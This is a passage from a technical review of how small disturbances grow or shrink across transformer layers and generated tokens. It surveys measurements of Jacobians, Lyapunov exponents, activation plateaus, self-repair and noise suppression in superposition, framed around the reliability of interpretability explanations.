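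This calculation is rough and gives little information about growth that occurs only in unusual contexts. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians of individual samples are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. They tried medians in place of means and considered leaving out prompts with extreme Jacobians. Reducing the influence of extremes makes sense for a lens, which is meant to capture what contexts have in common, but anyone studying error growth would want to keep the extreme cases. The GPT-2 replication had a similar problem, and leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400.

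Averages over contexts also don't show which directions are the most sensitive. Gurnee and colleagues split their vectors for intermediate concepts into a part made of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. An explanation could therefore reproduce 85 percent of such a vector's variance and still miss most of what determines the answer, even if small differences don't grow exponentially across layers.

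The stream can also respond abruptly to a gradual change. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the stream changed gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent of the depth, it stayed close to its state for one country or the other, switching sharply at a threshold. Two blends on either side of that threshold could be nearly identical at the input but far apart in the middle of the network, even though both would be readable.

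The network also seems to amplify the directions the lens finds more than it amplifies most others. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, a Jacobian-lens direction produced an output roughly ten times as large as a random direction did. The measurement is approximate because it leaves out the rest of the stream, which would normally affect the MLP's response. It also covers only the MLP and not the whole layer, so the tenfold difference isn't an amplification factor. But it suggests that an error in a concept the model is using could grow much faster than the random disturbances experimenters often add.

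## Measured growth of very small disturbances across layers

Anyone who has a model's weights can measure how much it amplifies small disturbances, because software can compute the exact derivatives of every layer. Several groups have done this for trained networks and generally found that individual layers can amplify some disturbances a lot, but the network as a whole amplifies them far less than you would expect from the figures for its layers.

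### How to measure a finite-time exponent

Computing a finite-time exponent requires $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value of a Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. The Jacobian is usually too big to write down. When Llama 3.1 8B processes 1,000 tokens, its residual stream holds about 4 million numbers, so the Jacobian has about 17 trillion entries. But the software that trains networks can multiply a Jacobian $J$ by any vector $v$ without building the matrix. The result $Jv$, a Jacobian-vector product, is the change in the output that a tiny disturbance in the direction $v$ would cause. A similar calculation run backwards gives $J^\top u$, the product of the transpose and a vector $u$.

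Power iteration uses these two products to find the most sensitive direction. It starts with a random $v$, computes $J^\top J v$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's stretching factor. Suppose $J$ stretches one direction by 3 and leaves another unchanged, and $v$ starts with equal parts of both. The ratio of the parts is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two, when the length of $Jv$ is very close to 3. Stopping too early can underestimate the largest stretching factor but can't overestimate it.

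A further correction is needed because the stream itself usually gets longer. Farid subtracts this growth from each layer's exponent:

$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \log \sigma_\ell - \log \frac{\|x^{\ell+1}\|}{\|x^\ell\|}$$

If a layer triples a disturbance in its most sensitive direction while the stream grows by half, the disturbance doubles relative to the stream, so $\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \log 2$.

### Sensitive layers in a less sensitive stack

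Farid applied this method to two small Pythia language models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The 70M model has 6 layers and the 160M model has 12. Farid measured each layer's exponent and the whole stack's, using eight prompts of 16 tokens and 10 rounds of power iteration. The coherence $\kappa$ is the whole stack's log stretching divided by the sum of the layers' log stretchings. It would be 1 if every layer's most stretched output direction aligned exactly with the next layer's most sensitive input direction.

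In the table, the last two rows follow from Farid's averages.

| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent per layer | 0.87 | 1.11 to 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Stretching of the worst direction by the whole stack | about 185 times | 800 to 1,200 times | about 220 times | about 1,050 times |
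| The same if all layers lined up | about 2,400 times | about $2 \times 10^8$ times | about 32,000 times | about $5 \times 10^{13}$ times |

Training makes the layers of the 160M model much more sensitive. Relative to the stream, a typical layer stretches a small disturbance in its worst direction by a factor of 1.8 ($e^{0.59}$) before training and 8.8 afterwards. But the whole trained stack stretches its worst direction about a thousandfold, roughly 50 billion times less than it would if the layers' worst directions lined up. In the 70M model, the whole-stack exponent settled within the first 3 percent of training, while the layers' exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint.

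In the trained 160M model, the worst disturbance grew about a thousandfold over the whole network, but only about fourfold relative to the stream. A sceptic could cite the thousandfold growth, which would turn an error of 0.1 percent into one as large as the original stream. But the whole-stack exponent, unlike the layers' relative exponents, includes the growth of the stream, which can be estimated from Farid's averages. The log stretchings of the 12 layers add up to about 31.6, and the relative exponents add up to about 26.0. The difference, 5.6, means that the stream became roughly 270 times as long, which leaves the fourfold relative growth. Because the published figures are rounded, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 10. The same calculation gives a factor of about 8 for the untrained model, so there is no sign that training made this kind of error growth worse.

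That is reassuring, but if a few huge coordinates dominate the length of the 160M model's residual stream, as they do in Pythia 12B, an error in the other coordinates may have grown considerably more than fourfold relative to the values it disturbs.

Farid reads the falling coherence as a sign that the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned during training. This may be right, but coherence can also fall when the alignment doesn't change. Suppose each of 12 layers multiplies every disturbance by 1.5, except along one direction of its own, where the factor is 2.4, and these 12 special directions are all at right angles to each other. The stack then multiplies disturbances by at most $1.5^{11} \times 2.4$, or about 208, and $\kappa$ is 0.51. If the factor of 2.4 increases to 14 and the directions stay the same, the stack's maximum stretching rises to about 1,200 and $\kappa$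 falls to 0.22. These numbers are very close to the ones Farid measured.

A more direct measurement also gives some reason to doubt that alignment gets worse. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions that each layer stretches most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the overlap was exactly at chance before training and about twice chance afterwards. When they left out the Jacobian's identity part, which comes from the skip connection, the overlap after training was nearly four times chance and highest in layers 6 to 14. So this model's layers started out unaligned, and training aligned them slightly.

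What would happen in a deeper model is less clear. The 6-layer and 12-layer models stretch their worst directions by about the same total amount, although the exponent per layer is twice as high in the 6-layer model. If training fixes the total, a 48-layer model would also amplify the worst relative error about fourfold. If training fixes the rate per layer, the factor would be about 230 at the 12-layer model's rate. Comparing two models that also differ in width can't show which is true, and Farid lists measurements above a billion parameters as an open problem. The short prompts are another limitation, because attention can become more sensitive as texts get longer.

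### Following one disturbance through the layers

Jaca and colleagues studied a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and measured the components of each layer separately. The MLP stretched disturbances along its most sensitive direction at every layer, and in all but the first few layers it enlarged even random disturbances on average. This stretching increased towards the end of the network. They repeated the layer-wise part of their work on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, with qualitatively identical results.

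Attention passes on an error in two ways. It averages vectors that contain the error, which can't enlarge the error by more than the attention weight matrices do. The error also changes the attention weights, so a position draws on a slightly different mixture of tokens. This second effect makes attention nonlinear and would vanish if each position attended to a single token. Jaca and colleagues found that attention was spread widely enough to keep the effect active throughout the network. The largest stretching factor of attention exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If that trend held generally, going from Farid's 16 tokens to the 3,096 that Jaca and colleagues allowed would make attention about 14 times as sensitive in the direction that stretches errors most.

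Jaca and colleagues then added small disturbances to the starting vector of one token and followed them through complete layers, including normalisation and skip connections. The disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, whereas the earlier results alone might suggest growth at every layer. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from the context most fully in these middle layers, and that the late shrinking reflects the model settling on a next token.

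They also fitted a power law to these disturbances and report an exponent of $0.993 \pm 0.007$. Readers could easily mistake this for a Lyapunov exponent, and an exponent of 0.993 per layer would mean growth by a factor of 2.7 at every layer. But the fit relates the size of a disturbance in the middle layers to its initial size $r$, and has nothing to do with depth:

$$\|\delta x^\ell\| \propto r^{0.993}$$

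An exponent of 1 means that doubling the initial disturbance doubles the later one. This is true of any smooth network when the disturbance is small, whether the network enlarges it twofold or a millionfold.

The exponent helps to interpret the plateau. In a chaotic system, differences also stop growing once they are as large as the system allows, but by then their size no longer depends on how they started. In the middle layers of this model, the size of the disturbances was still proportional to $r$, so they had stopped growing before reaching such a limit.

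This is fairly strong evidence against exponential growth through the middle of these two models, at least for an error in the starting vector. But an explanation introduces new errors at every layer. After a disturbance passes through ten layers, it points in directions that those layers tend to produce, while a new error at layer 10 may point in a different direction.

For very small $r$, the proportionality broke down and the disturbance settled at a constant size. Jaca and colleagues attribute this minimum size to the 16-bit numbers in their calculation. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.0005 apart, so the computer can't represent a smaller change. Measuring growth by running a model twice therefore requires keeping the disturbance above this minimum, a limit that exact derivatives largely avoid.

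### How many directions survive

The largest singular value describes only one direction. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical study of classifiers, defines an exponent for every singular value, and the full list shows how many directions grow or shrink. Fernando and Guitchounts computed all the singular values of every layer's Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a disturbance changes over the full depth.

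They summarise the result by its effective rank. With singular values $\sigma_i$ and $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, this is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The effective rank equals 7 if the network stretches seven directions equally and erases all the others. For Llama, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full stack. Gemma's full stack had an effective rank of 5.9. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so the model mostly learns this bottleneck during training.

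A low effective rank does not imply stability, because effective rank doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying every singular value by a million leaves it unchanged. A low rank does mean that an error's growth depends strongly on its direction. Suppose the stack stretches seven directions by 100 and erases the other 4,089. A random disturbance has only about 4 percent of its length in the seven directions, so it grows about fourfold, while an error entirely within them grows a hundredfold. Injecting random noise would therefore make this network look about 24 times as robust as it is to the errors it amplifies most.

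Fernando and Guitchounts also computed eigenvalues, which describe what happens to directions that a matrix doesn't turn. In the middle layers of Llama, only 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues were larger than 1 in size, which sounds as though most disturbances shrink. But eigenvalues can be badly misleading over a few dozen layers. Consider

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

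Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so any disturbance eventually dies out if every layer has this Jacobian. Yet the disturbance $(0, 1)$ becomes $(10, 0.5)$ after one layer. Its length is still about 10 after two layers and falls to about 0.2 after ten. The 10 in the corner of the matrix causes all of the growth, and the eigenvalues don't depend on it.

Mathematicians call such matrices non-normal, and the Jacobians of trained transformers are strongly non-normal, especially in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts tested the effect of this by scaling the corner part of each Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues fixed. Removing the corner part from Llama's Jacobians raised the effective rank of the full stack's Jacobian from 7.1 to 45.4. Scaling it up increased the size of the stack's Jacobian by several orders of magnitude. So the same learned structure reduces the number of directions in which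 disturbances survive and amplifies the disturbances in those directions.

Two features of the design limit what these results can show about error growth. First, Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, so an error could not reach other tokens or change which tokens a position attended to. This leaves out the part of attention that Jaca and colleagues identify as the source of attention's nonlinear amplification. Second, the eigenvalues and the scaling experiment use Jacobians averaged over 1,000 passages. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the singular values of averaged and individual Jacobians can differ greatly, based on four open language models and Jacobians from the middle layer to the last. As with the Jacobian lens, averaging can cancel large responses that differ between contexts, so it tends to hide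 growth.

Ostrow and colleagues also measured how strongly disturbances in particular directions affect later tokens. As expected, the directions that the Jacobian lens favours had larger effects than random ones. More surprisingly, so did the directions along which the model's activations vary most. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the Jacobian lens's directions after the first five directions. This matters because an imperfect explanation probably makes many of its errors in directions that the activations use. Qwen3-14B also had fewer strongly amplified directions than the smaller models. Ostrow and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more stable, though they did not study the effect of size systematically.

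### A report of chaos in the deep layers

One study seems to find the reverse of what Jaca and colleagues found. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, report that disturbances mostly shrink in shallow layers and grow in deep ones, and they conclude that the deep layers contain chaotic regions. They define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent between layers $m$ and $n$ as

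$$\lambda_{m,n} = \frac{1}{n-m} \ln \frac{|\delta_n|}{|\delta_m|}$$

for a very small disturbance $\delta_m$. This is a reasonable definition, and much the same as the finite-time exponent for a chosen direction. The experiment, however, measures something else.

Li and colleagues gave a 40-layer Qwen model the prompt "Cats are animals". They changed a single coordinate of one token's vector at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, either by 0.01 or by 1 percent of its value. They counted each coordinate of the next layer's output as divergent if it changed by more than the original disturbance, and as convergent otherwise.

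Judging each coordinate separately can make a growing disturbance look as if it is converging. The stream has 5,120 dimensions. If a disturbance of size 1 in one coordinate becomes a disturbance of length 10 spread evenly over all of them, each coordinate changes by only 0.14. Every coordinate then counts as convergent, although the disturbance has grown tenfold. With an even spread, the method detects no divergence until the disturbance has grown by more than a factor of 72. The convergence in the shallow layers is therefore compatible with the rapid early growth that Jaca and colleagues measured.

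The result for the deep layers is harder to dismiss, because a coordinate that changes by more than the size of the original disturbance does indicate growth. If half of the 5,120 coordinates were divergent, the disturbance would have become at least 50 times as long in a single layer. The two studies' results may differ partly because they track different disturbances. Li and colleagues introduce a new one at each depth, whereas Jaca and colleagues follow one from the bottom of the network. Late layers could stretch some new errors strongly and still shrink what remains of an early one. The MLP measurements by Jaca and colleagues also show the most stretching near the end of the network.

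Rounding may also contribute. Li and colleagues report that the stream grows by about 32 percent per layer up to layer 9 and about 8 percent after that. Larger numbers have larger rounding steps, and in a 16-bit format the steps in deep layers could easily exceed 0.01. Rounding differences would then look like divergence.

The experiment can't establish exponential growth across depth because it used one prompt and two hand-picked coordinates, and it tracked propagation through only one layer. It does give a reason to test errors introduced in late layers, which Farid's whole-stack exponent and the experiment by Jaca and colleagues don't test.

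### Sensitivity where the network has to decide

An average exponent can also hide large differences between inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped the exponent over the whole input space of small image and point classifiers. These were plain tanh networks without skip connections. In the simplest task, the network classified points on a plane as inside or outside a circle. After training, the exponent was large and positive in a narrow ridge along the circle and low on either side.

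The task requires this ridge because two points on opposite sides of the boundary can be very close together, and the network has to give them clearly different answers. It therefore has to amplify small differences there, and only there. Storm and colleagues found the same pattern in a 16-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy. The exponent was very small or negative for typical digits and higher for digits that the network was more likely to get wrong. When they altered a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

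Deeper networks had sharper ridges, but the total amplification on the ridge levelled off as Storm and colleagues added layers. They explain that the data determine how much amplification the network needs. If neighbouring points across the boundary are 0.01 apart and their outputs must differ by about 1, the network must amplify the difference by a factor of about 100, whatever its depth. That makes the exponent 0.58 per layer with 8 layers, 0.29 with 16 and 0.14 with 32. In chaos with a fixed exponent, doubling the depth would instead square the amplification, from 100 to 10,000.

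The similar total amplification in the two Pythia models would fit this account, but nobody has shown that it applies to language models. The ridges faded as Storm and colleagues made their classifiers wider, apparently because a wide network can separate the classes without stretching the boundary between them. Language models are far wider than these classifiers, so they may not have such ridges. However, Gurnee and colleagues saw Sonnet 4.5 switch abruptly between two countries as they blended one into the other, as a network with such a ridge would.

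*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also finds ridges along decision boundaries in networks with continuous depth. In one example, points near the boundary separated in every direction. In another, they separated across the boundary while converging along it.

The same error in an explanation can therefore be harmless on one prompt and decisive on another. Storm and colleagues found that training centred the exponents of their plane classifier around zero, with some inputs well above and others well below. The network amplified errors on some inputs and shrank them on others, which an average near zero would have hidden.

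### Layers that run in a loop

Some transformers apply the same layer repeatedly. The usual theory of chaos fits these much better, because the rule never changes and the loop can run indefinitely. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied looped attention layers that solve Sudoku puzzles. Their main model adds the attention output and the original input to the current state, normalises the result and feeds it back in, repeating this 16 times during training.

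Normalisation lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent to near zero, and only models with normalisation reached high accuracy on this task. The most successful models were weakly chaotic, with a slightly positive exponent of about 0.1 per loop, and Tomihari and Karakida found that they were sensitive to their initial state. Models built to settle into a stable state had negative exponents and did worse.

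An exponent of 0.1 enlarges a small error about fivefold in 16 loops and about 22,000-fold in 100 loops. Even so, accuracy kept improving when Tomihari and Karakida ran their main model for more loops than in training. Small differences in the state can therefore grow without spoiling the answer, perhaps because they grow mainly in directions that don't affect it.

These models normalise the residual stream after every addition, so it can't grow and dilute earlier errors as it does in most language models. They also lack MLPs, and every token can attend to every other. The exponent of 0.1 is therefore a poor estimate for an ordinary transformer. But it does show that a trained attention network can be chaotic and still work well, which weakens the argument that successful training rules out chaos.

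## Larger disturbances: plateaus, thresholds and self-repair

A growth rate computed from derivatives applies to disturbances too small to change the derivatives of any layer. An error in an explanation has a finite size, so the growth rate may not describe its effect. The network might absorb the error completely, or absorb it only up to some threshold and then change abruptly, and we can't tell which from the derivative at the starting point.

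Take a stream that is a single number between 0 and 1, and suppose that every layer turns $x$ into $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This moves numbers below 0.5 towards 0 and numbers above 0.5 towards 1. The derivative at 0 is zero, but an error there disappears only if it is smaller than 0.5. Six layers turn an error of 0.4 into 0.002 and an error of 0.6 into 0.998. Inputs of 0.49 and 0.51, on either side of the threshold, end up at about 0.001 and 0.999 after 12 layers, so the difference between them grows fiftyfold. The same network can therefore erase a large error in one place and amplify a small one in another. Trained language models seem to do something similar, though less cleanly.

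### Pushing an activation off course

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, ran GPT-2 small on 10-token texts and altered the residual stream at the last token, near the bottom of the network. They rotated the vector towards a random target without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68 percent of its length. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. The robustness therefore seems specific to states the model itself produces.

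KL divergence makes the plateau look flatter than it is. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a similar curve when they disturbed the stream after the last layer, where no later layer could correct the error. This is probably because KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, which also affected the layer-removal experiments. They therefore measured the distance between the final vectors. By that measure, the plateau slopes gently upwards from the start, and a steep rise follows. GPT-2 small passes on small errors at a lower rate than larger ones, but it doesn't erase them.

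Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations towards either another real activation or a random one, with 1,000 trials of each. On average, the steepest rise came after a push of about 21 units towards a real activation and 26 units towards a random one. A typical activation at that layer is 56 units long, so both thresholds are large compared with the error of a good explanation.

They also built artificial activations out of SAE features, matching how often the features occur and how similar their directions are. Pushing a real activation towards one of these had nearly the same effect as pushing it towards another real activation, but the artificial activations had weaker plateaus around them. An explanation that assembles the stream from a list of features can therefore produce activations that look realistic but are less robust to further errors than real ones.

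### The direction of the push

Heimersheim and Mendel originally reported that the model is more sensitive to pushes towards real activations than to pushes in random directions, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that a push towards another activation also subtracts the original one, which may cause much of the effect. They avoided this problem by pushing along the difference between two unrelated activations. The table gives their main results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, averaged over 2 million tokens. "Simulated" activations are random vectors with the mean and covariance of real ones.

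| Direction of the push | Effect on the model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Random, with every direction equally likely | Weakest of the random and activation-based directions |
| Difference between two unrelated activations | Stronger, and nearly the same for real and simulated activations |
| From the original towards another activation | Stronger still |
| Error of an ordinary SAE | Close to that of the difference between two simulated activations |
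| Error of an SAE trained to preserve the model's output | Weak up to a distance of about 50, then a sharp rise |

The average distance between two real activations at this layer is 82. The SAE errors generally produced a plateau in KL divergence, followed by a roughly linear rise.

Purely random noise is thus a poor substitute for SAE error, because it does less damage. Earlier work had called SAE errors pathological because they did much more harm than random noise of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim find that most of this difference disappears with the fairer comparison, though the match varies by layer. The last row of the table suggests that training moved the SAE's errors into directions that affect the output little, which is encouraging. But the sharp rise shows that those directions are safe only up to a certain distance. All of these curves are averages, and Lee and Heimersheim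 found the pattern less clear for individual tokens.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

If each real activation sits on a plateau, the space between two of them should contain a boundary. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such boundaries by blending the activations of two prompts after the first layer. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. As the blend shifted from the first prompt to the second, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two sentences that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a stable region, while dissimilar ones occupy different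 regions.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, with OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models showed no jump, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. A sharper jump helps an explanation whose errors stay inside a region but hurts one whose errors cross a boundary. In the larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs also behaved more alike, perhaps because a more capable model distinguishes even "mist" from "dust". If so, larger models may have more boundaries for an error to cross.

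Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, however, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, followed the blends through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, as the layers in the one-number example do. Holding the MLPs' outputs constant across the blends removed the plateaus, but holding attention's outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus were still present in a version of the model without the usual normalisation. The MLPs' Jacobians were largest at the boundary, so an exponent measured on a plateau would miss the most sensitive part of the space.

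A flatter plateau doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error, because Shinkle and Heimersheim measured a blend's distance from one activation as a share of its distances from both. If the two activations move apart faster than the blend moves away from the first, the plateau looks flatter even though the error has grown. So plateaus are compatible with the early growth Jaca and colleagues measured.

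*Transformer Dynamics* describes a more drastic experiment, in which the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B was moved to chosen points in a low-dimensional projection. The response depended on the layer and the point. In the lower layers, displaced states tended to move back towards the average path, as they would near an attractor. The average path is the same for every text, so a state that returned to it exactly would lose what was specific to its own text, which means this isn't quite error correction.

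### Why a network might suppress noise

One explanation for plateaus comes from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving features directions that are nearly at right angles. Each active feature then slightly changes the readings of all the others. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size. With 100 active features of strength 1, an inactive feature would therefore have a reading of around 0.16 when it should be 0. If later layers computed with such readings and added noise of their own, the errors could soon outgrow the signal.

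*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a way to remove errors from features that are either on or off. As long as every value that should be 1 is at least 3/4 and every value that should be 0 is at most 1/4, a threshold can restore them to exactly 1 and 0. No error then passes to the next layer, so the network can be arbitrarily deep. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also constructs error-correcting layers, which let a network of width $d$ emulate logical circuits of width roughly $d^{1.5}$ and any depth polynomial in $d$.

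The remedy is harder to apply to small networks than to single logical features. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* proposed a way to pack many small networks into one large one, but its noise turned out to grow too much from layer to layer. The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects the calculation. Suppose $T$ small networks, each $d$ neurons wide, share a large network of width $D$, and only $z$ of them are active at a time. Without noise suppression, the error is multiplied by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer. With suppression, the error in an active network at layer $\ell$ is only about

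$$\sqrt{(\ell-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

For example, suppose 40,000 networks of 4 neurons share layers of 40,000 neurons, with two networks active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, the error at layer 2 is 0.03 of the signal. It would double at every layer without suppression and exceed the signal six layers later, but with suppression it reaches only 0.19 by layer 48. The worst error over all possible inputs is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{z \log T}$, which is nearly 5 here and would make the error at layer 48 almost as large as the signal.

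The suppression works because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. Small errors in an inactive network stay below the threshold and are removed. An active network must pass on its signal, and the noise passes with it. The theory therefore suggests that a model would remove an explanation's small errors across thousands of inactive features, but might do little to correct an active feature with the wrong strength.

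The construction assumes that inactive networks tolerate some noise. It also leaves out the residual stream, although according to the sequel, the results extend to networks that have one. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the idea with hand-written weights. The test worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

This is a theory of how networks could compute, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to test whether they do. If a model suppresses noise but preserves features, a push along one feature should break the plateau sooner than an equally long push spread over several. They modelled the response as depending on

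$$\sum_i w_i |c_i|^p$$

where $c_i$ is the part of the push along feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to that feature. If $p$ is 2, mixtures of features get no special protection. If $p$ is above 2, they do.

For directions such as gender, wealth or language, the median $p$ in Gemma-2-9B was 2.3, compared with about 2 for random directions. Values for such features were also above 2 in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect is modest. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features needs a push only about 5 percent longer than a single feature does, and an even mixture of 100 needs one about 35 percent longer. The true exponent may be higher, because the directions are only guesses at the model's features. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, and using misaligned directions lowered it to values similar to those in the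 language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to superposition.

### Self-repair

Researchers have also found that networks can compensate for much larger errors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes once later layers have responded.

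The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers were working with a damaged input. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. It was also quite predictable there. At layer 23, a straight line relating compensation to the direct effect explained 92 percent of its variation. In contrast, replacing the output of early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, which suggests that self-repair offers little protection against errors in those layers.

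Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its own contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally reduce the preferred token's score. If an attention layer adds 1 to a score and an MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the attention layer's contribution also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The MLP shrinks errors in the attention layer's contribution in the same way.

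*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several model families, but it was irregular. For the same head, later layers might restore almost nothing on one token and overcorrect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons these were varied from prompt to prompt.

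Some of this repair is a by-product of normalisation. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 of the correct token's score of 15, and removing it makes the stream 2 percent shorter. The final normalisation then scales up the remaining 14.5 by about 2 percent, which adds back about 0.3, so the score falls by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Normalisation doesn't restore any of the missing information, and it rescales the other tokens' scores too.

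Self-repair is therefore evidence against the idea that every error grows through the layers. But both studies measured the score of only a single token, so an error could survive in parts of the stream that affect other tokens. Self-repair can also hide mistakes in an explanation. If the explanation wrongly leaves out a head and later layers compensate, the output looks almost right and the explanation seems better than it is.

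### Adversarial directions

Despite this robustness, a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Such adversarial inputs exist because small changes to many coordinates can add up. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 4,096 coordinates, each multiplied by a weight of 1/64 or $-1/64$. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 with random signs typically moves the score by 0.01. Matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the score by 0.64. This classifier has only one layer, so adversarial directions aren't evidence of chaos across depth.

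Language models also respond much more strongly to pushes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions they tried. Some of their directions came from a method that searches for the push with the greatest effect on later layers, much as an attacker would. Such a search can find a direction in which a small push leaves the plateau, one that thousands of random pushes would miss.

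Whether an explanation's error pushes the stream across a nearby boundary depends mostly on the error's direction. Suppose the stream has length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary lies 0.05 away, and the error has length 0.2. An error in a random direction typically moves the stream only about 0.003 towards or away from the boundary, so the stream will almost never cross. It does cross if the cosine between the error and the shortest path to the boundary is above 0.25. An explanation that consistently misses one important feature could easily have an error like that.

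The typical error on ordinary text may therefore be harmless even when the worst-case error is harmful. Averages over many prompts mostly measure the typical error. Someone who wants to rule out a rare dangerous behaviour has to look for the worst case by searching for prompts and directions in which the explanation fails.

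## Sensitivity across generated tokens

With greedy decoding, a language model always picks the token with the highest score, then runs all its layers again on the longer text. Usually a small error in the final vector doesn't affect the text, because the same token still has the highest score. Occasionally the top two scores are almost tied and the error changes which token is picked, so the model continues from a different text.

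*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs of one model on the same question that differed only in how the hardware rounded numbers. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was more likely, at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know".

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. Let $z(a)$ be the score of the winning token, $z(b)$ the score of a rival, and $\Delta z$ the change in a score between two runs. The rival overtakes the winner if

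$$\Delta z(b) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(b)$$

The left side depends on the disturbance, and the right side depends on how close the two tokens' scores already were. So if near-ties are common, the generated text can be unstable even when no layer amplifies an error.

### Latent differences and sudden jumps

Jaca and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model in which they found that disturbances stop growing after the first few layers. They changed the prompt's input vectors by a total of 2.5 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and let the model generate greedily. They wanted disturbances large enough to stand out from 16-bit rounding noise, but too small to change the first token.

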